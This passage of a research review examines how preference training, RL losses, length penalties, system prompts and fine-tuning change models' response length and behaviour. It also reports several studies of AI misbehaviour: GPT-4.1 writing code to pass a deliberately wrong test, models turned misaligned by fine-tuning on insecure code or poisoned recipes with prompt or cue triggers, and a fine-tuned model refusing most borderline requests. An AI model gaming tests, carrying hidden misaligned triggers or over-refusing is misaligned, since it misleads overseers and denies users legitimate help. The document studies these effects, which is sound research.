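Here y_t is the answer's t-th token, y_<t is the text before it, and π and π_ref are the probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_dispreferred), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so training widens the gap between the two rewards.

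Length can affect the loss because the sum has more terms for longer answers. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the dispreferred one has 100, and training lowers a constant stopping probability from 0.3% to 0.1%. The log probability of each continuing token then rises by about 0.002. The preferred answer has 200 more of these tokens, so its sum rises by about 0.4 more. The end-of-turn token becomes less likely, but each answer has one, so the change cancels out. The loss therefore falls without the model learning anything about content. Pairs with a shorter preferred answer have the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on the whole dataset.

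Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a small difference in length between preferred and dispreferred answers can make a model's answers much longer. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. After DPO on these pairs, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, produced longer answers. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where preferred summaries were 8% longer.

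The constant-probability model shows how a 5% difference could grow this much. The calculation uses the means and standard deviations of the dialogue data, treats the two lengths in a pair as unrelated, and starts from a reference model that averages 80 tokens. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when the stopping probability falls from 1.25% to about 0.54%, which raises the mean to about 186 tokens. With β = 0.5, the mean rises only to about 90. The mean doubles from 80 to 160 tokens when the probability of continuing at each step rises by only about 0.6%. The calculation leaves out everything a real model learns about content, so it shows only that the mechanism is strong enough to produce this much growth.

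Park and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the model's behaviour outside its training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on the trained models' own, longer answers.

The correction adds α × (length of preferred − length of dispreferred) to the difference inside σ. When the preferred answer is longer, this term already makes up part of the difference, so training widens it less, while pairs with a shorter preferred answer count for more. At similar average lengths, the corrected runs improved win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The tests covered one model size and two datasets.

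The later *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes an answer's likelihood so that length contributes less. This cut output length by 10% to 40% while improving performance. DPO does not always change length much. In Han's 2026 experiment, a round of DPO on 2,757 pairs about safety raised the already shortened model's median answer length only from 152 to 165 characters.

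### Length bias in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change response length even when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

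The original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by that answer's own length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. The penalty per token is then 0.01 for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one. Training discourages the short answer's tokens ten times as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because training encourages each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

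Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, at a time when many researchers took growing answers as a sign of better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, had written longer and longer answers during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the loss function might explain part of this growth.

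The correction, Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's contribution by the same constant. If the constant is 1,000, each token in a wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.001, so the total is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 1 for a 1,000-token answer. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, so the bias was not the only cause of growth. But under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had started to level off, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

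Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used for *A Long Way to Go*. The training code, as well as the reward models, may therefore have contributed to the length changes in that paper.

The direction of the bias depends on how many answers are wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that harder questions produce more wrong answers, which lengthens responses until the model can solve most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a simpler training method that also spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained only on correct ones. The effect can be small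 early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers to school mathematics problems at about 212 tokens and lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295, although the test covered only 100 problems.

A newer algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), keeps the division by length but can make answers shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that ignores answers whose probability has already changed too much in an update. GSPO clips whole answers and, with commonly used settings, removes more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining correct answers then push the model towards brevity. They also found that a model's answers shrank sharply when they trained it on one set of questions about images, but grew when they added a set of harder mathematics problems.

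To remove the bias, Liu, Yin and colleagues multiplied each answer's loss by its length. With this correction, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,940 tokens, compared with 2,611 under GSPO, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's averaged 11,014, compared with 6,757. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 2.9 percentage points higher for the smaller model and 6.9 higher for the larger. The researchers take the longer answers as evidence of greater ability, but the correction also changed how much the model learned from each answer, so the extra length may not have caused the gain.

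Removing the division by length therefore shortened answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment and lengthened them here. Two models trained on the same questions with the same reward can give answers of different lengths because their loss functions differ by a single line.

### Length penalties

Developers can also include length in the reward, usually to save computing costs. Two researchers tested the side effects by training Qwen3-4B and other small reasoning models on about 2,400 mathematics problems. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

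reward = 1 − α × σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeded the average for correct answers to the same question. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earned 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earned 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earned 0.71. Because the comparison was always with the model's other answers, the pressure to be brief continued as the answers shrank. The length included the reasoning as well as the final answer.

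The strongest penalties reduced Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. With α = 0.4, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition held up, but this was only a rough check. The researchers sampled one answer per checkpoint to each of the 30 problems, so the standard error was around nine percentage points.

They then tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model discloses in its written reasoning what influenced its answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model used the hint as a justification in its reasoning. The share of cases where it did rose with the length penalty, roughly in line with how much the penalty had shortened answers to mathematics problems. When asked about the hint afterwards, the penalised model was also more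 likely to admit having used it, even when given the original model's reasoning.

Shorter text explains only part of the increase. The researchers used the original model's faithfulness at each length to calculate what the rate would be if training had changed only the mix of lengths. This left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B checkpoint they examined. Some of that remainder could reflect a change in which questions the hint affected, since the rate covers only answers that switched. An earlier experiment found that length penalties reduce faithfulness, but it counted any mention of certain keywords, even when the model mentioned the hint only to reject it.

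Other side effects were undesirable. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling errors in a long text that contained one error. The original model was right in 94% of attempts, usually after checking every word. The penalised model was right in 84%, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a time. The difference in accuracy is only about 2.3 standard errors, but the change of strategy was visible in the reasoning. Asking the model to work step by step restored the original strategy.

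In a coding task, the most heavily penalised model often left out existing code that it should have copied. It stopped doing so when the researchers reordered the code so that a necessary change came near the end. On requests involving fraud and deception, three penalised models refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often, while their overall refusal rates changed only slightly. A comparison on 100 ordinary chat requests showed no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information. All the models were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

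### Side effects of shorter examples

Imitating short answers can also have side effects. Han tested the Korean model on two behaviours that the 519 rewritten examples did not target. One was its willingness to say that a question about social groups lacks enough information to answer. The other was whether it included risk warnings in answers about investments, such as that the customer could lose money.

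For the social questions, Han trained control models on the same 519 prompts but with the original long answers. The models trained on the short, rewritten answers named a person or group 0.82 percentage points more often than the base model on average, while the controls did so 1.53 points less often than the base model. Models trained on the long answers cut to the length of the rewritten ones fell in between. Length may therefore have contributed, but Han could not determine which feature of the examples was responsible. The test allowed only 16 tokens per response, so the difference can't simply come from the trained model having less room for caveats.

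The effect on investment warnings was much larger and more closely tied to length. Training on the short answers reduced the measured rate of warnings by about 22 percentage points. When Han assigned the base and trained models the same response length, the gap shrank to three to five points at 400 characters or more, and to about zero at 200 characters or fewer. The base model therefore showed most of the same drop when it had to be brief.

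Short answers can still contain the warnings if the training data does. Han trained another version on answers written under an instruction to include them, but left the instruction out of the training data. Warnings rose by 59.7 to 82.1 percentage points at every assigned length, although this version's answers were shorter than the base model's. The exact figures are uncertain because the two automatic detectors of warnings agreed much less on some models' text than on others'. Han also could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of investment answers.

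## System prompts and fine-tuning compared in the same experiment

A developer can train a model to write briefly and also ask for brevity in the prompt. Separate studies of prompts and training can't show whether the two effects add up or whether one changes the other. A few experiments have varied both in the same model. In the clearest of them, response length was the behaviour that the researchers trained.

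### Window shifting

In early 2026, two researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short or long answers and varied the length instruction paired with those answers during training. They expected the model to learn more when the instruction contradicted the examples. A model told to "Respond briefly" would write briefly anyway, so training on short answers to that request teaches it little. It is unlikely to give short answers when asked for great detail, so training has to change it more to make them probable. They called the method window shifting because they wanted to move the whole range of lengths the model produces under different instructions.

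They placed the instructions, which they called prefixes, at the start of the user's message. The untrained model wrote the example answers under a generation prefix, which specified their length. A training prefix accompanied those answers in the fine-tuning data, and an evaluation prefix accompanied the test questions after training. The three could differ, so a model might train on fairly short answers under a request for long ones and then be tested with a request for medium ones.

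The prefixes came in six groups, from "short" to "very long", with four wordings in each group to keep the model from memorising one phrase. Some runs used no prefix. The questions came from Alpaca, the same instruction set that Zhao and colleagues used. The researchers removed questions with only one sensible answer length, such as a request for a haiku. Most datasets had 500 examples.

Two ratios summarise each run:

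m = (mean length before training, with the training prefix) ÷ (mean length of the example answers)

u = (mean length after training, with the evaluation prefix) ÷ (mean length before training, with the evaluation prefix)

The first ratio, m, measures how badly the training prefix fits the examples. If m is 4, the examples are a quarter as long as what the model would have written under that prefix. The second ratio, u, measures the resulting change in length. If u is 0.5, training halved the length of the answers.

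The researchers averaged u over all the evaluation prefixes and plotted it against m on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about −0.5, so u is roughly 1/√m. Training on examples four times shorter than the training prefix would normally elicit therefore halved the length of the model's later answers.

A slope of −1 would have meant complete transfer. The model would have adopted the examples' length under the training prefix, answer lengths under the other prefixes would have kept their usual ratios to it, and an m of 4 would have cut answers to a quarter of their length. So about half of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried over to the average evaluation prefix.

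The effect of training varied a good deal around the average. It was largest when the evaluation prefix was the same as the training prefix, and it tended to weaken as the two became less alike. Answers to a "short" prefix were easier to lengthen than to shorten further, probably because they were already close to the minimum length. Longer examples also produced somewhat longer answers at the same value of m.

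The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models, using one dataset of fairly short answers. The last two columns of the table show results with the "short" evaluation prefix. They compare the model whose training prefix gave the shortest answers with the untrained model and with a model trained on the same examples without a prefix.

| Model | Slope | Variance explained by the line | Shortest answers, compared with the untrained model | Shortest answers, compared with training without a prefix |
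|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.47 | 98% | −19% | +1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.43 | 95% | −0.5% | +9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.43 | 97% | −15.9% | −9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −0.42 | 90% | −0.4% | +30.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | 92% | +3.3% | +27.1% |

The slopes are similar across three developers' models. With an m of 4, they imply average answers between 52% and 56% of the original length. The lines fit closely, but each runs through only a handful of points that are already averages, which makes a close fit easier to get.

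However, window shifting was not a better way to get very short answers, since only GPT-4.1 nano wrote less after training with a contradictory prefix than after plain training. Judging by the last two columns, plain training cut Qwen's answers to the "short" prefix by about 24% and Llama's by about 19%, while none of the training prefixes made them noticeably shorter than before training. The researchers suspect that they chose poor training settings for these two models, which they trained on a different service, but they did not test this.

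### Loss of control through the prompt

The result was probably disappointing because training weakened the models' response to length requests. The researchers measured this response with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's mean lengths under the different evaluation prefixes, divided by the average of those means.

Suppose a model's responses average 100, 200 and 300 tokens under three prefixes, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.41. If training halves all three lengths, the coefficient stays at 0.41 because the prefixes still have the same relative effect. If training instead moves the lengths to 140, 150 and 160, the coefficient falls to 0.05, and the user then has almost no influence on length. GPT-4.1's coefficient was 0.81 before training.

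| Training prefix | After training on fairly short answers | After training on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Medium short | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Medium long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fairly short answers without a prefix made its responses shorter but left it as responsive to length requests as before. Training on the same answers with a "very long" prefix removed most of that responsiveness. When the training answers were long, the "short" prefix reduced responsiveness the most. Training on long answers without a prefix also reduced it somewhat, so omitting the prefix does not fully prevent the loss.

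The coefficient of variation is an imperfect measure of how well a model follows length instructions. It reflects how much the lengths vary but ignores their order, so a model that wrote its longest answers to "Respond briefly:" would still score well. A single prefix can also account for much of a drop in the coefficient. If a model learns to answer "very long" requests briefly, it loses its longest answers and much of the spread, even if it treats every other request as before.

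Even so, the results show a weakness in comparisons that use one prompt. Two fine-tuned models can produce responses of the same average length under that prompt but respond quite differently when a user asks for more detail.

Most of these runs placed the training prefix in the user's message. When the researchers moved it to the system prompt but left the evaluation prefix in the user's message, the trained model followed requests for short answers slightly better, but the confidence intervals nearly always overlapped. Mixing examples of several lengths preserved more of the model's responsiveness.

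The effect also did not carry over to a second behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 coding problems with one deliberately wrong test case and counted how often it wrote code to pass that test anyway. Before fine-tuning, system prompts for and against this cheating had very different effects on the model. After fine-tuning on 100 honest solutions, the model cheated far less, and the system prompt that had accompanied the examples made little difference.

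### Company identities in Gemma-2-9B

*Who Do You Think You Are?* (Canivel, 2026), a student project from a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, tested whether information about which company owns a model leads it to behave in ways that suit that company's business. Canivel first gave Google's Gemma-2-9B system prompts about its maker, then fine-tuned it on text about invented companies.

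In the prompt experiment, Gemma answered 129 questions under each of six conditions: four system prompts that told it that it was Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, a neutral system prompt, and no system prompt. According to the project's documentation, *Corporate Identity Awareness & KPI-Driven Behavior in LLMs* (2026), the condition had no detectable effect on response length (F = 0.65, p = 0.66) and accounted for 0.4% of the variance in token counts.

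The experiment rules out large shifts in length, such as those from the comma ban, but it could have missed small ones. Gemma's answers without a system prompt averaged about 291 tokens, with a standard deviation of 168. If the answers were independent, the difference between any two conditions had a 95% margin of error of about 41 tokens, or 14% of the average.

The system prompts did affect Gemma's answers. When given a Google, Meta or Anthropic identity, Gemma mentioned the company or its product in 71% to 77% of answers to 48 questions. The rate was 42% for OpenAI and zero without a company identity. The rates for two invented companies were 94% and 96%, so Gemma was following the prompt and did not need training data about the company.

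Other role prompts do affect length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that answers were systematically longer with a persona than without one. The increase was largest in Qwen models and much smaller in Gemini, Claude and GPT models. The result may differ from Canivel's because a persona can imply a way of speaking, while a company's name gives little indication of how much to write.

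For the second experiment, Canivel trained four rank-4 LoRA adapters, one for each company, on 100 examples each for 15 steps. TokenMax earned money for every token its model wrote, so Canivel predicted longer answers. SafeFirst depended on a reputation for safety, OpenCommons promoted open sharing, and SearchPlus made its money from advertising and was supposed to prefer brief answers.

In TokenMax's first run, a bug replaced 88 of the 100 training answers with short default text, so the supposedly verbose model trained mostly on brief answers. Canivel corrected the data so that every answer had at least 300 tokens and retrained the model. Without a system prompt, the new version averaged 271.5 tokens, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 290.7, even though the training was meant to make answers longer.

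The result is weak evidence about whether training can lengthen Gemma's answers. The baseline covered 48 questions. If the trained model answered the same number, the margin of error on the difference is about 67 tokens, so a real increase of 40 tokens would be compatible with the data.

The examples may also have been too close to Gemma's normal length. Gemma already wrote about 290 tokens per answer, so examples of a little over 300 tokens would have given it little to learn. In the window-shifting experiment's terms, m would have been close to 1. Canivel suggests instead that a rank-4 adapter can't override a model's usual answer length. However, Han's rank-8 adapter drastically shortened a larger model's answers, so small adapters can change length considerably when the examples differ sharply from the model's own answers.

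Canivel also gives the token counts of single answers to the question "What is machine learning?". The untrained model wrote 469 tokens. TokenMax wrote 44 without its system prompt and 148 with it. Both TokenMax answers are much shorter than the average of 271.5 tokens, so they may come from the first, faulty version. If so, the system prompt partly restored the length that training had removed, though only for one question.

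### Refusals and the CautionCorp control

Training had a clearer effect on refusals. Canivel tested the models on 30 borderline requests, without a system prompt, and identified refusals by phrase matching.

| Model | Requests refused, out of 30 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma-2-9B | 18 | 60.0% |
| OpenCommons | 19 | 63.3% |
| TokenMax, corrected data | 19 | 63.3% |
| SearchPlus | 22 | 73.3% |
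| SafeFirst | 26 | 86.7% |

With its system prompt, SafeFirst refused all 30. Most of its caution therefore remained without the prompt. In the same set of models, self-promotion appeared only with the system prompt, when they named their company in 21% to 88% of answers. Testing only one of these conditions would have given a misleading picture of either the refusals or the self-promotion.

System prompts alone had no clear effect on refusals. In a larger test with 70 requests per identity, Gemma refused 46.1% of requests when the system prompt gave it a real company's identity and 54.3% when it had a neutral prompt or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.138).

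Canivel initially concluded that SafeFirst had inferred from the business text that caution was good for the company. The reported p-values are 0.020 for SafeFirst against the untrained model and 0.036 for SafeFirst against OpenCommons. Both are one-sided, meaning that only a higher refusal rate for SafeFirst counts as evidence. The two-sided values are about 0.04 and 0.07, so the second comparison misses the usual threshold of 0.05. None of these values is corrected for the number of models and hypotheses Canivel tested.

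Comparing SafeFirst with the untrained model may also overstate the effect of SafeFirst's particular training, because training on any business text may have made Gemma more cautious. An adapter trained only on business documents refused 73.3% of the requests according to the project's documentation, or 76.7% according to Canivel's article. SafeFirst refused only three or four more requests than that adapter.

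SafeFirst's result could also have come from the style of its training answers, which were full of caveats. The model could have picked up this cautious style without drawing any conclusion about the company's interests. To test this, Canivel added a control called CautionCorp, which kept the cautious style but dropped the safety-based business model. According to the documentation, this control falsified the business-motive explanation, and the refusals came from the tone of the training text.

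A replication on Qwen2.5-7B gives very weak evidence in the same direction. The untrained model refused one of 30 requests (3.3%), SafeFirst three (10.0%) and CautionCorp four (13.3%). These counts give no sign that the business motive added anything to the effect of the style, though a test of this size could not have detected a moderate contribution.

*Beyond Creed* (2026) found a similar result when it compared several wordings of safety training for small models, again with LoRA adapters and little data. Some wordings used a creed that presented safety as part of the model's identity. A matched version without identity language worked best in all three model families, improving scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by 14.7 to 25.9 percentage points over the baseline. An effect that seems to come from a model's identity can therefore depend on other features of the training text.

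The size of the adapter mattered even more than the content in Canivel's project. The refusal rate was 86.7% at rank 4, 83.3% at rank 8, 53.3% at rank 16 and 10.0% at rank 32. The documentation attributes the drop to larger adapters destroying Gemma's safety training. Nobody had checked the phrase matching against human labels, so some of the drop could also come from refusals worded in ways it missed. The same kind of training text can appear to make a model more cautious or much less cautious, depending on the adapter's rank.

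Results can also vary by chance between training runs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The rate at which the models complied with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, which is about the size of SafeFirst's increase over the untrained model.

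### Conversational tone

Companies that want a particular style from a model must choose between a longer system prompt and fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) compared the two methods for voice assistants, whose answers should sound natural when a computer reads them aloud. Restack, a company that sells a framework for deploying custom models, sponsored the research.

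They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Short sentences and short words raise the score. The formula doesn't include the answer's total length. For training, they had another model write questions and answers from Wikipedia and simplify each answer until it scored at least 75. They then tested three models on 1,000 new questions.

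| Model | Conversational answers with a detailed system prompt | Conversational answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 97.6% |

The fine-tuned models in this table were trained on 9,000 examples, but 100 were enough to bring both OpenAI models above 90%. For the small Llama model, the result with 100 examples ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

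One problem with the comparison is that Marquardt and Brule selected the training answers with the same score they used for the test, so the fine-tuned models were trained directly to score well on it. People might judge the difference in conversational tone to be smaller.

The system prompts also differed. The models without fine-tuning were told to write in a conversational tone, be concise, use one to four sentences and aim for a Flesch score above 60. The fine-tuned models were told only to use a conversational tone. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra instructions, which might have encouraged compressed, formal prose. Running all the models with both prompts would have separated the effects of training and instructions.

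Marquardt and Brule did not report response lengths, but they published each model's answer to one question about software development. The two OpenAI models wrote 36 and 33 words with the detailed prompt, and 50 and 49 after fine-tuning. All four answers had three sentences, so the fine-tuned models wrote longer sentences, and their higher scores came from shorter words. Llama wrote a very long answer with the detailed prompt, ignoring the four-sentence limit, but only 58 words after fine-tuning. One question can't establish an average, but these answers show that a comparison of tone can also be a comparison of length, and that whether fine-tuning makes answers longer or shorter can depend on the model.

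Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements in a larger experiment on personalisation, *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, a Llama model with a description of the person in its system prompt, and two versions fine-tuned by preference methods on the earlier ratings. One fine-tuned version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other adapted to the individual.

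Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the prompted one, and adapting to the individual added little. The fine-tuned models were also more verbose, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, so length may explain part of the preference for them.

Verbosity increased even though Kirk and colleagues had tried to prevent length from influencing the ratings. When they collected the original data, they instructed the models to keep every answer under 50 words. The models may still have learned to write more from length differences below that limit, since small differences in preference pairs had that effect in Park and colleagues' experiments.

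### Effects that depend on the training prompt

In the window-shifting experiment, the change was largest when the test instruction matched the training instruction. Other trained behaviours also depend on this match, sometimes so strongly that they seem to disappear under a different prompt.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports seven experiments on this problem, starting from inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers request an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request and doesn't adopt it in general. In one experiment, the training data taught a model to answer playfully in French, and the inoculation prompt asked for playfulness. When tested without that prompt, the model was less playful, as intended, but also used less French.

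Prompts unrelated to the behaviour could have a similar effect. Those used in training included a remark about the rotation of Venus and a persona who designs perfume. In five of the seven experiments, some trained behaviours became weaker when these prompts were absent from the test. One experiment was inconclusive, and in the other, which taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the behaviours generalise better. Each data point came from a single training run, so the size of the effect in any one experiment is uncertain.

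Replacing a fixed training prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored at least part of the missing behaviour, which suggests that the model had tied what it learned to the exact prompt. With inoculation prompting, the rephrasings often restored the unwanted behaviour as well.

A standard system prompt can have the same role. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that deleting the default line "You are Qwen..." from the training data largely neutralised this effect in Qwen2.5-32B.

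*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much misalignment a system prompt can reveal after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models general questions. Without a system prompt, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up only 20% of the training data.

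A cue in the question could also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

These experiments did not measure length, but a response length learned in training could depend on the system prompt in the same way. A model trained on short answers under a company's system prompt might write briefly for that company's customers but at its old length when tested without the prompt. An evaluator would then wrongly conclude that training had not affected length. Testing without a system prompt isn't neutral if every training example had one. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation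 Prompting Results*, the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a system prompt can become a cue for the learned behaviour, even when the text between them varies during training.

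## Whether length is a confounder, a mediator or a consequence

A new system prompt or a round of fine-tuning often changes both the length of a model's responses and its behaviour. Researchers tend to call length a confounder and adjust for it, by comparing answers of equal length or adding length to a regression. Adjustment removes a bias if length influenced which answers received the treatment, meaning the new prompt or fine-tuning. If the treatment changed the length, adjustment can hide a real effect or produce one that doesn't exist.

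### Causal graphs for response length

A causal graph shows variables as letters and direct causal influences as arrows. In the graphs below, X is the treatment, such as a new prompt or a round of training. L is response length, Y is the behaviour under study, and S is the score a judge or other measuring instrument gives that behaviour.

| Role of length | Graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← L → Y, and X → Y | A company sends only its longest answers through a fact-checker (X), and long answers contain more errors |
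| Mediator | X → L → Y, and X → Y | A prompt shortens answers, which leaves less room for errors |
| Influence on the score only | X → L → S, and X → Y → S | A prompt lengthens answers, and the judge favours long answers |
| Consequence | X → Y → L | Training makes a model refuse more often, and refusals are short |

Statisticians traditionally used "confounder" for a variable that precedes the treatment and is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, point out that this is too broad, because adjusting for some of these variables adds bias. They propose that a confounder is a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some minimal adjustment set. Adjusting for such a set removes the bias only if the analyst includes every variable in it. All the definitions they compare exclude variables that the treatment affects.

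Length meets this condition in the fact-checker example, because each answer already has a length when the company decides whether to check it. A simple comparison could make the fact-checker look harmful, because the answers it checks had more errors to begin with. In an experiment on prompts or training, the experimenter chooses the prompt or the weights before the model writes anything. Response length can't have influenced that choice, so it is not a confounder in the strict sense.

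The order of events within an answer can help to distinguish a mediator from a consequence. A model usually refuses in its opening words and stops soon afterwards, so the short length is a consequence of the refusal. Length often contributes to factual errors, because each extra sentence is another chance to make one. Both directions can occur in the same answer. A model may correct its own mistake, which lengthens the text, and the extra text may contain further errors. A graph with one arrow between length and behaviour simplifies such cases.

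If length affects only the score, changing the length would leave the behaviour the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a judge's verdict from an "oracle" verdict, which would apply the definition of a harmful answer without error. Evaluators want to compare models by the oracle verdict but can observe only the judge's. A judge whose errors vary with length can therefore score two equally safe models differently, and a more accurate judge would remove that difference.

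Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing rates that measure different things. Their example is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Attack success rates measured under different length caps have a similar problem, because the lower cap may cut off an answer before a harmful passage.

### The looser use of "confounder"

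In their length correction for the AlpacaEval benchmark, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call length both a "confounder" and a "mediator". Both words can be right, depending on which cause the researcher has in mind. If the question is how switching from one model to another changes a judge's score, length comes after the switch and is a mediator. If the question is how the quality of an answer affects the score, the graph is different:

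quality ← model → length → score, and quality → score

When the choice of model affects both quality and length, and length affects the score, some of the association between quality and score has nothing to do with the judge's response to quality. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) shows that adjusting for a variable in length's position removes this part of the association, even though the variable is not a common cause of quality and score. Calling length a confounder is reasonable in this case. The argument weakens if good answers need more words, because quality then affects length, and adjusting for length removes part of quality's effect on the score.

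The looser use also makes sense for the length of training examples, which researchers fix before training starts. Suppose one dataset contains long, cautious examples and another contains short, neutral ones. If the trained models behave differently, the researchers might attribute the difference to caution, but the length of the examples could also explain it.

However, the length of training examples and the length of a model's responses are separate variables. Han trained some of the Korean models on long answers cut to the length of the short, rewritten ones. These models still wrote about 1,300 characters per answer, almost exactly as many as models trained on the full answers. Any effect of the shortened examples therefore did not come from shorter responses.

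Cutting the examples also changed their content. The share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with hedged statements fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, because these tended to come late in an answer. Matching the length of training examples therefore left the change in content as another possible explanation.

### Mean length when some answers are refusals

If refusals are shorter than other answers, a change in the refusal rate changes the mean length even when nothing else does. With a refusal rate of r,

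mean length = r × mean refusal length + (1 − r) × mean compliance length

where compliance length is the length of the answers that don't refuse. The table applies this formula to an invented model and two modified versions of it.

| Version | Refusal rate | Refusal length, tokens | Compliance length, tokens | Mean length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 60 | 400 | 366 |
| More refusals | 40% | 60 | 400 | 264 |
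| Shorter compliant answers | 10% | 60 | 287 | 264 |

Both modified versions have the same mean, but their users would notice different changes. The first version refuses four times as many requests and answers the rest as fully as before, while the second refuses no more often but gives shorter answers. If every refusal had 60 tokens and every compliant answer had the length shown, the median would be 400 tokens for the first version and 287 for the second. A histogram, or separate means for refusals and compliant answers, would also show the difference.

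When the refusal rate rises and compliant answers get shorter at the same time, the formula doesn't give a unique split between the two effects. A model that refuses 40% of requests and averages 287 tokens when it complies has an overall mean of about 196 tokens, which is 170 below the original. Refusals account for 102 of those 170 tokens (60%) if the refusal rate is changed first, but only 68 (40%) if the compliant answers are shortened first. Anyone who reports such a split should state the order or average the two results.

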